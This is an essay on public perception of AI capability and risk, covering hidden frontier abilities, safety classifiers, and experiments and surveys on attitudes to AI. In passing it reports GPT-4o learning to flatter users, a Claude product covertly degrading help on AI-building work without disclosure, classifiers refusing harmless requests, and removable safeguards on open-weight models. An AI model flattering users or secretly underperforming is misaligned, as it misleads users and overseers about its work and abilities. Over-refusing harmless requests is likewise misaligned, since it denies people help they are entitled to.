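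A consistent bias is worse because the model learns it too. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 after users found that it praised almost anything they wrote. According to Infobae, the company said it had given a lot of weight to users' immediate reactions, such as clicks on the thumbs-up button. Because people liked being flattered, the model learned to flatter them.

Karpathy also gives a commercial reason, in a passage that Willison quotes. He says technical work is worth more to business customers, so the largest part of developers' teams works on making models better at it.

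This explains a good deal, but advice is improving too. The fall in factual errors that OpenAI reported in August was on medical, legal and financial questions, which are close to what ordinary users ask. A program can check parts of much of that advice, such as a tax rate or a filing deadline. Code is also only partly checkable, because it can pass every test and still be insecure or hard to maintain.

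Some of the difference may also come from what people can measure. Developers can use programming tests both to train a model and to produce a score to publish. Nobody has an equivalent score for condolence letters, so an improvement or decline there could go unreported. When OpenAI announced in November that it would retire GPT-5.6, one user quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* called it "the last great writing model". This is weak evidence of a decline, because users also protested when OpenAI retired GPT-4o and GPT-4.5.

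In 2025 there were rumours that OpenAI had a "universal verifier", which would extend this kind of training to every subject. The Decoder reports that nothing concrete had come of these rumours by the time of Karpathy's post.

### The car wash and the codebase

Karpathy illustrates the difference with a question from the viral videos about whether to walk or drive to the car wash. A system that treats this as a question about distance may recommend walking, even though the car has to be there to be washed. At the same time, he says, Codex can work for an hour and coherently restructure a whole codebase (all the code that makes up a piece of software).

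Testing its changes and trying again helps Codex. The voice mode has to answer immediately and gets no signal when its answer is wrong.

The comparison changes the model, the tools, the time allowed and the price all at once, so it can't show how much of the difference comes from the task and how much from using an old model. A fairer test would give the car-wash question to the model inside Codex. If that model gets it right, the videos mainly show that the free product was out of date. If it gets it wrong, they show that a model can do hard technical work and still fail at an easy question.

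Checkable rewards also matter for judging danger because they exist for hacking. A program can test whether an attack on another program works, and Karpathy lists finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities among the things Codex does well. Someone who asks a chatbot only for recipes and letters would therefore miss more of the progress in hacking than in most other fields.

His argument makes a large hidden gap more plausible for cyberattacks than for the practical work of making a biological weapon. Developers can train models on biology questions with known answers, but a laboratory experiment may take days or weeks to give a result and can't be run a million times overnight.

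### Abilities that developers hold back

In June 2026, Anthropic released essentially the same model under two names, according to *Behold Mythos!* by the education company DeepLearning.AI. Selected partners received Claude Mythos 5, while subscribers could buy Claude Fable 5, which came with classifiers that check each request for signs of work on cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, copying the model or building advanced AI. When a classifier flags a request, Fable either refuses it or passes it to Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's less capable previous flagship, and the user is told which model is responding.

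A partner who asks about a flaw in a web server therefore gets the full model's answer, while a subscriber who asks the same question gets a refusal or an older model's answer. The subscriber sees only what Anthropic sells to the public, so they can't tell what the full model can do. Anthropic also warns that the classifiers make mistakes, so they will block some harmless requests.

Users can judge a model much better if they know when a safeguard is affecting its answers. At launch, Fable was designed to give worse help with building advanced AI without telling users. A careful researcher could have tested Fable on this kind of work and wrongly concluded that it lacked the ability. The policy analyst Dean W. Ball called the hidden safeguard "shockingly hostile", and Anthropic soon replaced it with refusals and handovers that users can see.

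OpenAI says that the public version of GPT-6 Astra refuses advanced cybersecurity requests. OpenAI also puts safeguards on the free model. Infobae reports that OpenAI's safety framework classifies GPT-6 Luna as having "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry. Luna is weaker than Sol and Astra, but OpenAI still considers it capable enough to need safeguards. For these abilities, the free model's small size may therefore explain less of what users don't see than Karpathy's argument suggests, and OpenAI's blocking of answers may explain more.

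Such refusals reveal little about what a model can do. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that a model can or can't plan a serious cyberattack, asks it for a plan, and gets none. If safeguards would stop a capable model 99% of the time, and an incapable model would never produce a workable plan, the person's estimate of the chance that the model is capable should fall only from 50% to 49.7%. Most people never make such a request, so they learn even less.

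Specialists have trouble with this too. Another user quoted by TechRadar complained that GPT-5.6 Sol was the only model usable for cybersecurity research and that none of the newer ones came close. That complaint is consistent with the newer models refusing more often, being worse at the work, or needing different instructions.

Because of the same uncertainty, a company should not use its restrictions as proof of its model's power. Subscribers would see the same refusals if Anthropic had exaggerated what Mythos 5 could do. *Behold Mythos!* reports that some observers suspect the company of stressing safety to persuade the market that it has the most powerful technology. No independent evaluation of Mythos 5 was available when the article appeared. Only people with access to the unrestricted model can determine whether Anthropic exaggerated, so it matters who they are and whether they depend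 on the company.

### How large the gap is, and how long it lasts

Developers have often kept their newest models from the public for only weeks or months. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a small group in early April 2026, and subscribers could use Fable 5 by June. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and Luna for programming and other work tools on 22 September, and Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Gets GPT-6 And Intelligent UI For Interactive Answers* reports that they reached ordinary chats about two weeks later. But subscribers did not get every ability. They got Fable's general skill at writing software but not its full ability to attack software, which Anthropic limited to its partners.

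Open-weight models can also give people access to the blocked abilities. Developers publish the numbers that make up these models, so anyone with suitable hardware can run them and try to remove their safeguards. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models trail the frontier by about four months, though the lag may differ in particular fields such as hacking or virology.

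If the estimate is about right, a curious person with technical skill can run a model in autumn that is roughly as capable as what the best companies had in early summer, and see for themselves what it can do. That weakens any claim that the public has to take the companies' word for it. It is also worrying, because a criminal can run the same model, and safeguards on Fable or Astra do nothing to stop them.

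Most people, though, will use the default model in ChatGPT or Gemini rather than look for an open-weight one. A determined person may be able to find a model only a few months behind the frontier, but what most people see could lag much further behind.

Frontier models have some of the same faults that ordinary users notice. In June, Fable 5 ranked first on an index of general ability compiled by the testing company Artificial Analysis, but only 15th on a measure of how well models avoid giving a wrong answer when they should refuse or admit that they don't know. So people who complain that AI makes things up have found a real weakness that is not limited to cheaper models, though they can't tell from it how well the same model writes code.

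Many people who stress the gap have something to gain from it. Karpathy helped found OpenAI, and both OpenAI and Anthropic charge for their stronger models. When free users turn on deeper reasoning in ChatGPT, they see a box headed "Get smarter answers" that offers a paid subscription.

However, commercial interest doesn't always favor the same claim. In August, OpenAI objected when The Decoder described free users as having a weaker product, presumably because OpenAI wants the free version to look good too. The Decoder doesn't sell AI models, and it found the difference in quality "hard to miss" in its own testing. This finding is better evidence than a company's word, although the site didn't publish a controlled comparison.

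People who use AI heavily for technical work may overestimate it for much the same reason that free users underestimate it. They mostly see it do one kind of work, the kind that is easy to check and retry. A programmer who watches an agent finish several days' work in an hour may expect the same in a courtroom or a hospital, where mistakes can take months to show and can't always be undone. Karpathy himself says that heavy technical users are the most prone to "AI psychosis", by which he seems to mean being overawed rather than ill.

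It isn't clear how common this mistake is. Researchers could ask programmers and other people to predict how well the same model will do on legal, medical and laboratory tasks, then compare their predictions with the results. If programmers are right about code but too optimistic about everything else, they are overgeneralising. If they are more accurate than other people in every field, they have learned something from working with the strongest systems that free users are missing.

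Programmers' experience with AI agents is directly relevant to the risk of cyberattacks. Attackers and defenders both need to find security flaws, so a programmer who has watched an agent find and fix them has good reason to worry about attackers using one too. The same programmer has no such experience with virology and has to rely on the same reports as everyone else.

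## Experiments on using chatbots and on reading warnings

A programmer who works with AI agents may worry about AI less than a neighbour who never uses a chatbot, but comparing the two can't show that using AI is the reason, because people who like technology are more likely to use it. In a randomised experiment, researchers choose at random who uses a chatbot or who reads a warning. The groups should be alike on average at the start, so a clear difference in their answers afterwards probably comes from what they did or read.

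### Three office tasks with ChatGPT

The largest experiment on chatbot use took place in July 2023, about eight months after ChatGPT's release. For *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) recruited 1,041 working-age adults in the UK through the polling company YouGov. All of them had ChatGPT accounts, but most were close to beginners. Only 30% used ChatGPT at least once a week, and 23% said they never used it.

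All participants improved an email about a workplace dispute, judged how persuasive two opposing texts were, and answered questions about a complicated text. The researchers encouraged 504 of them to use ChatGPT for these tasks and asked the other 537 not to. The typical participant finished the whole survey in 28 minutes.

Afterwards, people in the ChatGPT group were 7 to 10 percentage points less likely to agree that "AI poses a serious threat to humanity" or that the government should limit some forms of AI. They were also 5 to 8 points more likely to think that AI would benefit people like them, or that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks.

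With about 500 people in each group, chance alone could easily produce a difference of up to 6 points on a question that divides people evenly. So a gap of 7 to 10 points is unlikely to be due to chance, but the true effect could be as small as a point or two or as large as 16 points.

Haslberger and colleagues think they may have underestimated the effect, because even the people who worked without ChatGPT already knew something about it. Complete newcomers might have had more of a "wow" reaction.

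Any change in the answers about humanity is odd, because getting help with an email is almost no evidence about whether AI could escape human control. One possible explanation, drawing on Slovic's work, is that using AI for a few useful tasks made it seem more familiar. Another is that people who had just used ChatGPT took "AI" to mean ChatGPT. If so, they may have been right that the ChatGPT of 2023 was no threat to humanity, but we can learn very little from their answers about their views on more powerful systems.

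### Who felt safer at work

On average, using ChatGPT did not make people more afraid for their jobs, although Haslberger and colleagues had expected it to. The ChatGPT group was no more likely to expect to lose their job within five years, either to software or to a person with better technical skills. The researchers considered whether people had found ChatGPT too weak to replace them, or so useful that they expected to gain from it. They favour the second explanation because the vast majority of those who used ChatGPT rated it as useful.

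The average hides some movement in opposite directions. These are the shares who thought they were likely to lose their job to someone better with technology:

| Group | Without ChatGPT | With ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 13% | 7% |
| Men | 8% | 10% |
| People with a degree | 11% | 8% |
| People without a degree | 6% | 14% |

The rise among people without degrees was statistically significant, and the fall among graduates was not. If the pattern is real, the same tasks reassured some people and alarmed others. But the researchers also split the sample by age and occupation, and with many comparisons between small groups, a few will look striking by chance.

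People in the ChatGPT group were more in favour of government retraining schemes but less in favour of limits on AI. Haslberger and colleagues' explanation is that these participants expected to benefit from AI themselves but thought others might not.

The published version, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia's *Rage against the machine?* (2025), makes a narrower claim about policy than the 2024 working paper, which concluded that using ChatGPT led people to support more progressive social policy and to place themselves further to the left. The published abstract keeps the finding on job risk but mentions only greater support for "activating" policies, which help people into work. The University of St.Gallen's summary of the published article, *Does AI change what people expect from government?* (2025), still reports that the ChatGPT group liked AI more and wanted fewer restrictions. The figure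 of 7 to 10 points comes from the working paper.

### Other experiments on use

People's attitudes to AI may depend on how they use a chatbot. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Use matters*, Flaßhoff, Anicker and Marcinkowski (2025) had people spend three 20-minute sessions with ChatGPT. Using it made them more accepting of AI, more so when they explored it with some guidance than when they used it to get something done. Exploring it also encouraged what the researchers call "solutionism", the belief that technology can solve all the world's major problems.

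Flaßhoff and colleagues warn that this kind of use can produce uncritical beliefs about AI's future abilities. "Uncritical" fairly describes how someone forms a belief after an hour with a chatbot, but the belief isn't necessarily wrong. Some high hopes for AI in the early 2020s have held up better than the evidence at the time suggested they would.

Other results suggest that a short chat has a more limited effect. In April 2023, when many people had hardly used a chatbot, Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues had some of their 220 participants chat briefly with one based on GPT-3.5. The conversation changed how people felt about that chatbot, but not how they felt about AI in general (*First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments*).

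That seems to contradict the British experiment, where people changed their minds about humanity's future. The difference in sample size may partly explain this. If Schmidt and colleagues had split their sample in half and asked the same agree-or-disagree question, chance could have produced a gap of up to 13 points, so they would usually have missed an effect of 7 to 10 points. The activities also differed, and people may learn more about AI's usefulness from three successful work tasks than from one short conversation.

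In June 2023, Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano ran a similar experiment with 402 US residents for *P(doom) versus AI optimism*. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe such as human extinction. One group talked to ChatGPT or a companion chatbot (Replika or Anima) for at least 10 minutes, while the other went straight to the survey (Hedrih, 2026, *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research*).

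Most participants disagreed with statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world". Lonelier or more neurotic participants tended to view AI less favourably, and those more comfortable with technology viewed it more favourably. These are correlations within the sample, so they can't show how the chat affected attitudes. They do suggest that much of people's attitude to AI was formed before the chat, which may limit how much ten minutes of conversation can change it.

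Longer or more personal conversations don't reliably have large effects either. In *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions*, 52 people chatted with an AI as they would with a friend for five days, and also kept a journal for comparison. They rated the chatbot as slightly more alive after the chats (3.28 against 3.00), but not as significantly more humanlike. In *Attitudes towards AI counseling*, people's general attitudes to AI were about the same before and after they talked to a counselling chatbot, whether the researchers had told them it was an AI or a human.

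These samples are too small to rule out modest effects, and five days is short compared with the years many people have now used chatbots. Over a longer period, other things can outweigh the goodwill from one useful session. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) found that acceptance of AI in Switzerland was lower after ChatGPT's launch than before it.

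### Headlines about catastrophe

Critics of catastrophic warnings often argue that talk of human extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 participants in the United States, the second had 1,500 each in the United States and the UK, and the third had 4,800 in the United States.

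Participants saw five headlines, each with a short opening text. Depending on the group, the headlines were about AI as a threat to human existence, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news stories, all in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in tone between newspapers wouldn't affect the results.

Reading headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average rating rose by 0.28 in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also used a scale from 1 to 10, where the average rose by 0.31, but that rise might have been due to chance. The effect is probably real but small, about 7% of the five-point scale's range.

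The wording of that question makes the result harder to interpret, because respondents rated how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each problem. Someone can believe that AI could wipe out humanity but almost certainly won't. Hoes and Gilardi noticed after the first experiment that the question combined the two, and they separated capability, likelihood and impact in the later experiments. Their clearest evidence of an effect is still on the capability question.

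The experiments found no consistent evidence that reading about AI catastrophes distracts people from immediate harms. Every group rated immediate harms as more likely than catastrophes, including the group that had just read about catastrophes. In the first experiment, headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capacity for immediate harm by 0.18 points on a five-point scale, perhaps because any alarming story about AI makes its other dangers seem a little more real.

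The best evidence for the distraction argument came from the second experiment, in which people rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale after reading about existential risk. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, so three or four would be expected to look significant even if the headlines had no effect. Once corrected for the number of tests, the result fell just short of the usual threshold for significance. In the larger third experiment, ratings were 0.11 points higher, a difference well within chance.

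This doesn't fully refute the distraction argument. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, points out that the experiments test what individuals think, while critics are often worried about institutions. A research funder with one grant to give has to choose between work on biased software and work on extinction, even if readers can care about both. Surveying more people wouldn't show how that funder chooses.

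### Telling people that AI will arrive sooner

UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) describes an experiment by political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang on whether telling people that a danger is close makes it feel less distant. They randomly assigned 2,440 US adults to a control group or to read that "transformative AI" would cause job losses by 2026, 2030 or 2060.

Reading any of the three forecasts raised concern about unemployment compared with reading none, but it made no difference to the policies people supported. On the whole, people who read the earlier dates were no more concerned about losing jobs than those who read the later ones, and no more supportive of a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining.

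A second account from UC Merced, *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), adds that earlier dates made people slightly more anxious about their own jobs but hardly changed when they expected the losses to happen. People who are told that mass job losses are two years away but still expect them much later may not believe the forecast. The experiment is therefore better evidence that giving people a date in a survey doesn't convince them than that they would be unconcerned about a danger they believed was close.

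Earlier work on automation also suggests that information can change people's beliefs about a risk without changing the policies they support. Haslberger and colleagues describe a 2022 series of studies by Zhang with this result. They also cite an experiment by Gallego and colleagues in which information about technological risk made people more likely to support slowing technology down, but not more likely to support compensating those who lose out. Whether information changes policy views therefore seems to depend on which policy the researchers ask about.

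These results partly support the trust view, which predicts that new facts will change people's estimates more than their policy preferences. The British ChatGPT experiment fits this view less well, because doing three tasks with ChatGPT reduced support for limits on AI about as much as it changed anything else.

### Humanlike language and frightening text

Melanie Mitchell argues that people worry about the wrong things when they picture AI as a mind, and other critics blame journalists and companies for saying that AI "thinks" or "decides". In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether such words affect how the public sees AI. They collected responses from 900 people in the United States between January and May 2026 and kept the 815 who did well enough on a reading test.

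Most participants read seven or eight pages of neutral articles, either about large language models or about the systems that recommend films and products. The researchers wrote two versions of each. Both said that nobody fully understands the models, but one referred to how they "think and make the decisions they do" and the other to "the mechanisms behind them". Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading.

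The wording made almost no difference. The researchers measured 13 outcomes, including views on who is to blame when AI does harm, whether humans could lose control of it and whether it would replace doctors and teachers. When they combined the results for the two kinds of technology, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of the outcomes and was inconclusive on the other. Hou and colleagues point out that years of reading about AI that "thinks" might have an effect that one session doesn't.

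Another 97 people read three unedited articles about severe dangers from AI, one of which compared its potential power to that of nuclear weapons. The researchers added this group to check that a single reading session could change opinions at all. Afterwards, these people viewed AI's effect on society less positively and had less confidence that safety testing works. The result was inconclusive on whether humans might lose control of AI, the question closest to the articles' warnings.

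The change in people's view of AI's effect on society is the more convincing of the two. Hou and colleagues asked participants the same question before and after reading, and found a Bayes factor of about 147,000, meaning the data were about 147,000 times more probable if opinions had changed than if they had not.

For safety testing it was about 37 to one, which also sounds strong, but everyone answered one set of questions about testing before reading and a different set afterwards. If the later questions tended to produce more doubtful answers, confidence would appear to fall even if nobody had changed their mind. Comparing the two versions of the neutral articles avoids this problem, because both groups answered the same questions in the same order. But the researchers compared the frightened readers only with their own earlier answers. Comparing them with the people who read neutral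 articles would be a better test.

The frightening articles may also have led people to write about a chatbot in more humanlike terms. Hou and colleagues call the evidence for this strong, but the Bayes factor was about 2.7, and elsewhere they describe a Bayes factor of 2.9 as weak.

### A public talk at Harvard

The most dramatic figures come from a non-randomised study. On 11 March 2026, about 180 people at Harvard came to hear Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for 13 minutes, then discussed objections with the physicist Greg Kestin for 35 minutes and took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of the 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event.

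Survey respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, assuming that companies developed it largely unimpeded. The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%. The average rose much less, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 respondents didn't change their estimate.

The median exaggerates the change because people chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and Kestin and Soares counted each answer as the middle of its range. The median answer was in the 40–60% range before the event. Enough people then chose a higher range to move it to 60–80%, so the median rose by 20 points even though 61% of the audience chose the same range both times.

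The survey had no control group, so it isn't clear how much of even the smaller change the arguments caused. Although the survey was anonymous, people who had just listened to a speaker for an hour may have given the answer they thought he wanted. The audience had also chosen to attend a talk about human extinction. Their median estimate before the talk was ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023, although the researchers were not asked to assume that companies would be unimpeded. The speaker and the moderator reported the results themselves.

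The event changed newcomers' estimates the most. Of the 15 people who said they had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it. This fits the common-sense idea that an argument has more effect on people who haven't heard it before. But respondents didn't report how much they already knew until after the event, and someone whose mind Soares had just changed may have decided in retrospect that they hadn't known much.

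### Comparing use with warnings

The results are mostly consistent with the idea that using AI makes people less worried and reading about it makes them more worried. But the experiments measured such different things that they can't show which effect is stronger.

| Experiment | People | What people did | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haslberger and colleagues | 1,041 | Three work tasks, with or without ChatGPT | 7–10 points less likely to see a threat to humanity or want limits |
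| Flaßhoff and colleagues | Laboratory participants | Three 20-minute ChatGPT sessions | More acceptance, especially after exploring |
| Hoes and Gilardi | 10,800 | Read five headlines | AI seemed more capable of catastrophe, by about 0.25 points out of 5 |
| Menon and Zhang | 2,440 | Read a forecast of job losses | Slightly more concern, same policy views |
| Hou and colleagues, main groups | 718 | Read neutral articles in two wordings | Almost no difference |
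| Hou and colleagues, risk group | 97 | Read three articles about severe dangers | Less positive view of AI's effect on society; no control group in the test |

The message experiments are larger, since it is easier to show someone a headline than to supervise their use of a chatbot. But reading five headlines takes a few minutes, while participants in Flaßhoff and colleagues' laboratory experiment spent an hour with ChatGPT. Headlines could have a smaller effect than chatbot use because reading affects people less than doing, or just because it took less time.

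The results also come in different units. Haslberger and colleagues counted how many people agreed with a statement, while Hoes and Gilardi averaged ratings. If 28 out of 100 people each move up one point on a five-point scale, the average rises by 0.28. The share who agree rises by 28 percentage points if all 28 move from "neither" to "agree", but doesn't change if they all move from "strongly disagree" to "disagree". So an average change of 0.28 could be a bigger effect than a 10-percentage-point change in agreement, or a much smaller one.

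None of these studies measured the same people's opinions again weeks later. In ordinary life, people repeatedly use chatbots and read about harms such as AI-assisted fraud, and the order may affect their opinions, as it does with other warnings. A simple experiment could test this by having half the participants use a chatbot and then read a warning, while the other half read the warning first.

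### Changing someone's mind is not the same as correcting it

None of these results shows that people became better at judging AI. An article that makes someone more worried, or a chatbot that makes them less worried, can make their view of the risk more or less accurate, depending on how worried they were before. To tell which has happened, researchers need a standard to compare people's answers with.

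Testing an AI shows what it can do. Suppose Anna has a list of ten tasks, and a current system can do five of them. She doesn't know which five, so she gives each task a 50% chance of success. One way to score her is to count success as 1 and failure as 0, square the gap between each probability and the result, and average the squares. A perfect score is 0, and Anna gets 0.25.

Anna then reads an article about how powerful AI has become and raises every estimate to 70%. Her score worsens to 0.29 because she loses more accuracy on the five tasks the system can't do than she gains on the five it can. If she instead watches the system at work, she might learn to give 70% to the tasks it can do and 30% to the others, which would improve her score to 0.09.

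If a survey asked Anna how capable AI is in general, it would show a large effect from the article, which made her judgement worse, and no effect from watching the system, which improved her judgement but left her average estimate at 50%. Vafa and colleagues compared people's expectations with models' real answers, but most experiments on attitudes use general questions like this one.

Nobody can score an estimate of human extinction like this, and Kestin and Soares's results show how hard it is to find a substitute. Before the talk, self-described experts and people who knew little about the subject gave similar estimates. Afterwards, those who knew less gave higher ones. If the experts were the better judges, the talk moved newcomers away from the right answer, but if the experts had stopped listening to new arguments, the newcomers may have learned something the experts didn't. There were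 only ten experts, so the comparison is weak evidence for either interpretation.

The audience also became more confident, and people who raised their estimate of the risk tended to gain confidence too. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign of "greater clarity". But people usually feel surer after hearing an hour of persuasive arguments for one side, even if the arguments are wrong.

### Early chatbots and current agents

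The people who used ChatGPT in these experiments mostly did so in 2023, so they learned little about current agents. Haslberger and colleagues acknowledge this problem for fears about jobs. According to the University of St.Gallen, they expect that these fears may grow as AI becomes more powerful and companies use it more.

In Flaßhoff and colleagues' experiment, exploring ChatGPT made people more hopeful about what technology could do and more accepting of AI. Someone who watches an agent finish a week's programming in an hour might be alarmed by its power, but they might also be delighted, as people were in 2023 when ChatGPT fixed their emails. So people who say the public would take the dangers seriously if it saw frontier AI at work may be only partly right. Seeing it could well raise people's estimates of what AI can do while lowering their estimates of the danger.

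No published experiment appears to have tested this by randomly assigning members of the public to watch a frontier agent at work. A good one would have one group watch a current agent, a second use an ordinary chatbot, and a third read about the agent's test results. Participants would answer separate questions about capability and danger, and predict how the agent would do on new tasks so that their accuracy could be scored. The demonstration would also need to include the agent's failures, because showing only successes would exaggerate its abilities.

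Two newer studies should help a little. *How Do People Reason about Social Protection in the Age of AI?*, by Haslberger, Gingrich and Emmenegger, describes a plan to show videos to 3,000 people in the United States and 3,000 in Germany. One video gives experts' predictions about AI and the economy, and another simulates meeting an AI as a coworker or competitor. This would test experience and warnings in one experiment, although watching a simulated encounter is quite different from having a real one. *The Microfoundations of Economic Attitudes in the Age of AI* describes an experiment that corrects people's beliefs about the risk of automation in their own jobs. This comes closer to measuring how accurate people's beliefs are, provided that the estimates used to correct them are accurate.

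### Does it matter who gives the warning?

There also seems to be no published experiment that compares how people react to the same warning about catastrophic AI when it comes from an AI company, an independent scientist or a government. One of the closest results is from an online experiment about AI's environmental effects, in which it made little difference whether the message came from a scientist or a journalist. Neither was selling the product, though, so the result gives little evidence of how people would react to a company.

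*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes an experiment in which AI experts read one of four texts. Three were by well-known writers on technological danger: the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the software engineer Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a *WIRED* article that didn't mention existential risk. The experiment could show which text persuades experts most, but not whether the author's name affects the result, because the name and the argument change together. To test that, researchers would have to give everyone the same text and change only the author's name.

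People might discount a warning that carries OpenAI's or Anthropic's name because it also advertises how powerful the product is. Or they might take it more seriously because companies don't normally tell customers that their products could be dangerous. Both reactions are reasonable, and which one people have probably depends on what the company is asking for. Readers have more reason to be suspicious if the warning comes with a request for rules that would hurt the company's rivals than if it comes with a decision to delay a profitable release.

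## Surveys of users, non-users and rising concern

Survey researchers don't assign people to use a chatbot or read a warning, so surveys are worse than experiments at showing what changes people's minds. But surveys cover far more people over a longer time, and several pollsters were running them during the alarming AI news of September 2026. They found that people who use AI are less worried about it than people who don't, yet the public is more worried than it was before ChatGPT existed.

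### Calm users in a worried country

Gallup's *AI*, a 2025 survey, asked US adults whether AI is the latest in a long line of advances that people will learn to use to improve their lives, or is very different from earlier technology and "threatens to harm humans and society". They split evenly, with 49% choosing each description. But 71% of daily users of generative AI (programs like ChatGPT that produce text or images) chose the first description, compared with 35% of people who never used it.

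Each description combines a claim about how new AI is with a claim about whether it will do good or harm. No answer suits someone who thinks AI is unprecedented and will do enormous good, or someone who thinks it is an ordinary but harmful technology, like cigarettes. So although daily users are more hopeful about AI, they may not think a catastrophe is any less likely.

Chatbot use has grown, but so has concern about AI, although Gallup had suggested that acceptance might follow as use expanded. *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), found that 49% used chatbots in February 2026, up from 33% in 2024. In the same survey, 40% expected AI to be bad for society over the next 20 years and 16% expected it to be good, while 63% said it was advancing too quickly. By June, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily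 life, up from 37% in 2021, according to SSRS (2026), a survey firm that works with Pew.

Pew's measure of concern had already reached 52% in August 2023, when only 18% of adults had used ChatGPT. Over the next three years, the share who had used it rose to 44%, and concern ended at the same level. Wider use did not bring the acceptance that Gallup thought might follow, but there is little sign that it made Americans more worried either.

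Changes in Pew's question could explain some of the growth in use. In 2024, Pew asked only people who had heard at least a little about chatbots, and asked whether they had "ever used" one. In 2026, it asked all respondents whether they use chatbots. Removing the awareness requirement could have raised the figure slightly by including people who use a chatbot without knowing what it is called, but the new wording could have lowered it by leaving out people who tried one and gave up. These changes are unlikely to account for all of the 16-point rise.

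Rainie and Anderson (2026), in *Human Purpose in Peril*, also found rapid growth. In their survey for Elon University, the share of adults who had used a large language model in the past week rose from 52% in early 2025 to 65% in May 2026. The 65% is well above Pew's figure for people who use chatbots at all, and three months of growth can't explain the difference. People may disagree about what counts as use. Gottfried and colleagues found that 60% read the AI summaries above search results, and some of them may not think of this as using AI.

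### How use and worry can rise together

Worry can rise among chatbot users while they remain less worried than non-users, even if chatbots change nobody's mind. Suppose that 20 out of 100 people use a chatbot, and that 6 of them are worried about AI, along with 40 of the 80 non-users. Then 30 of the non-users, 15 of them worried, start using a chatbot because their employers ask them to. Nobody has changed their mind, but the share of users who are worried has risen from 30% to 42%, because the newcomers are more anxious than the enthusiasts who started first.

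Now suppose that alarming news makes 10 more people worried, five in each group. Worry rises to 52% among users and 60% among non-users. Overall, use has risen from 20 people to 50 and worry from 46 to 56, yet users have been less worried than non-users throughout. Even if chatbots had calmed five of the new users, total worry would still have risen, from 46 to 51.

A Danish study found this kind of self-selection. In spring 2022, before ChatGPT existed, researchers asked 5,899 people whether the benefits of AI in healthcare outweighed the risks. They surveyed the same people again in 2024, by which time 1,195 of them had tried ChatGPT. Of those who later tried ChatGPT, 62% had thought in 2022 that the benefits outweighed the risks, compared with 35% of the others.

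Gallup's results also suggest that many users were more hopeful to begin with. People who used smart devices such as robotic vacuums were roughly 20 points more likely to choose the reassuring description than people who didn't. Owners learn very little from a robotic vacuum about whether AI threatens society, so the gap probably reflects the kind of people who buy these devices. Attitudes can also affect who uses AI. In the same survey, 64% said they would resist using AI for as long as possible, and worry had probably kept some of them from using it.

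A newer survey found a much smaller gap. Chapman University surveyed 1,221 American adults in April 2026 for its annual study of fears. 46% of weekly AI users feared that AI would harm politics, compared with 55% of people who never use it, according to Gazzetta.gr's Greek report, *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*. The gap may be smaller because anxious people had started using AI, as in the invented example, or because Chapman asked about politics, and a helpful chatbot gives people little reason to feel safer about elections.

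### Young adults

Young Americans use AI more than older Americans and are more negative about it. Gottfried and colleagues found that 57% of adults under 50 used ChatGPT, compared with 28% of those aged 50 and over. Among adults under 30, 48% expected AI to be bad for society, compared with 37% of those aged 50 and over.

This doesn't contradict Gallup's results, because young users could still be calmer than young non-users. But it suggests that frequent use is not enough to make a whole generation comfortable with AI. Young people have most of their careers ahead of them, so they may have more to fear from automation. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that people who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about other aspects of AI, but that views didn't closely follow age.

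The pattern is reversed in Russia. Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026) describes an online poll of 1,800 adults in early November, which asked whether fears of AI escaping human control were justified or exaggerated. Among people under 30, 49% called them justified, compared with 68% of those over 60. The newspaper reports that more than 60% of all respondents called the fears justified, but its figures for "definitely" (18%) and "rather" justified (41%) add up to 59%.

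Young Russians probably also use AI more than their elders. If so, heavier use is associated with more worry in one country and less in another. Job prospects, politics or the news may affect young people's opinions more than how often they use chatbots.

### Asking the same people twice

The Danish researchers could see whose opinions changed, which Pew's comparisons of national averages can't show. Among people who had been unsure about AI in healthcare in 2022, 29% of those who later tried ChatGPT came to think that the benefits outweighed the risks, compared with 14% of those who didn't try it. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, education and diabetes. People who started with a definite opinion showed no clear shift for or against AI after using ChatGPT.

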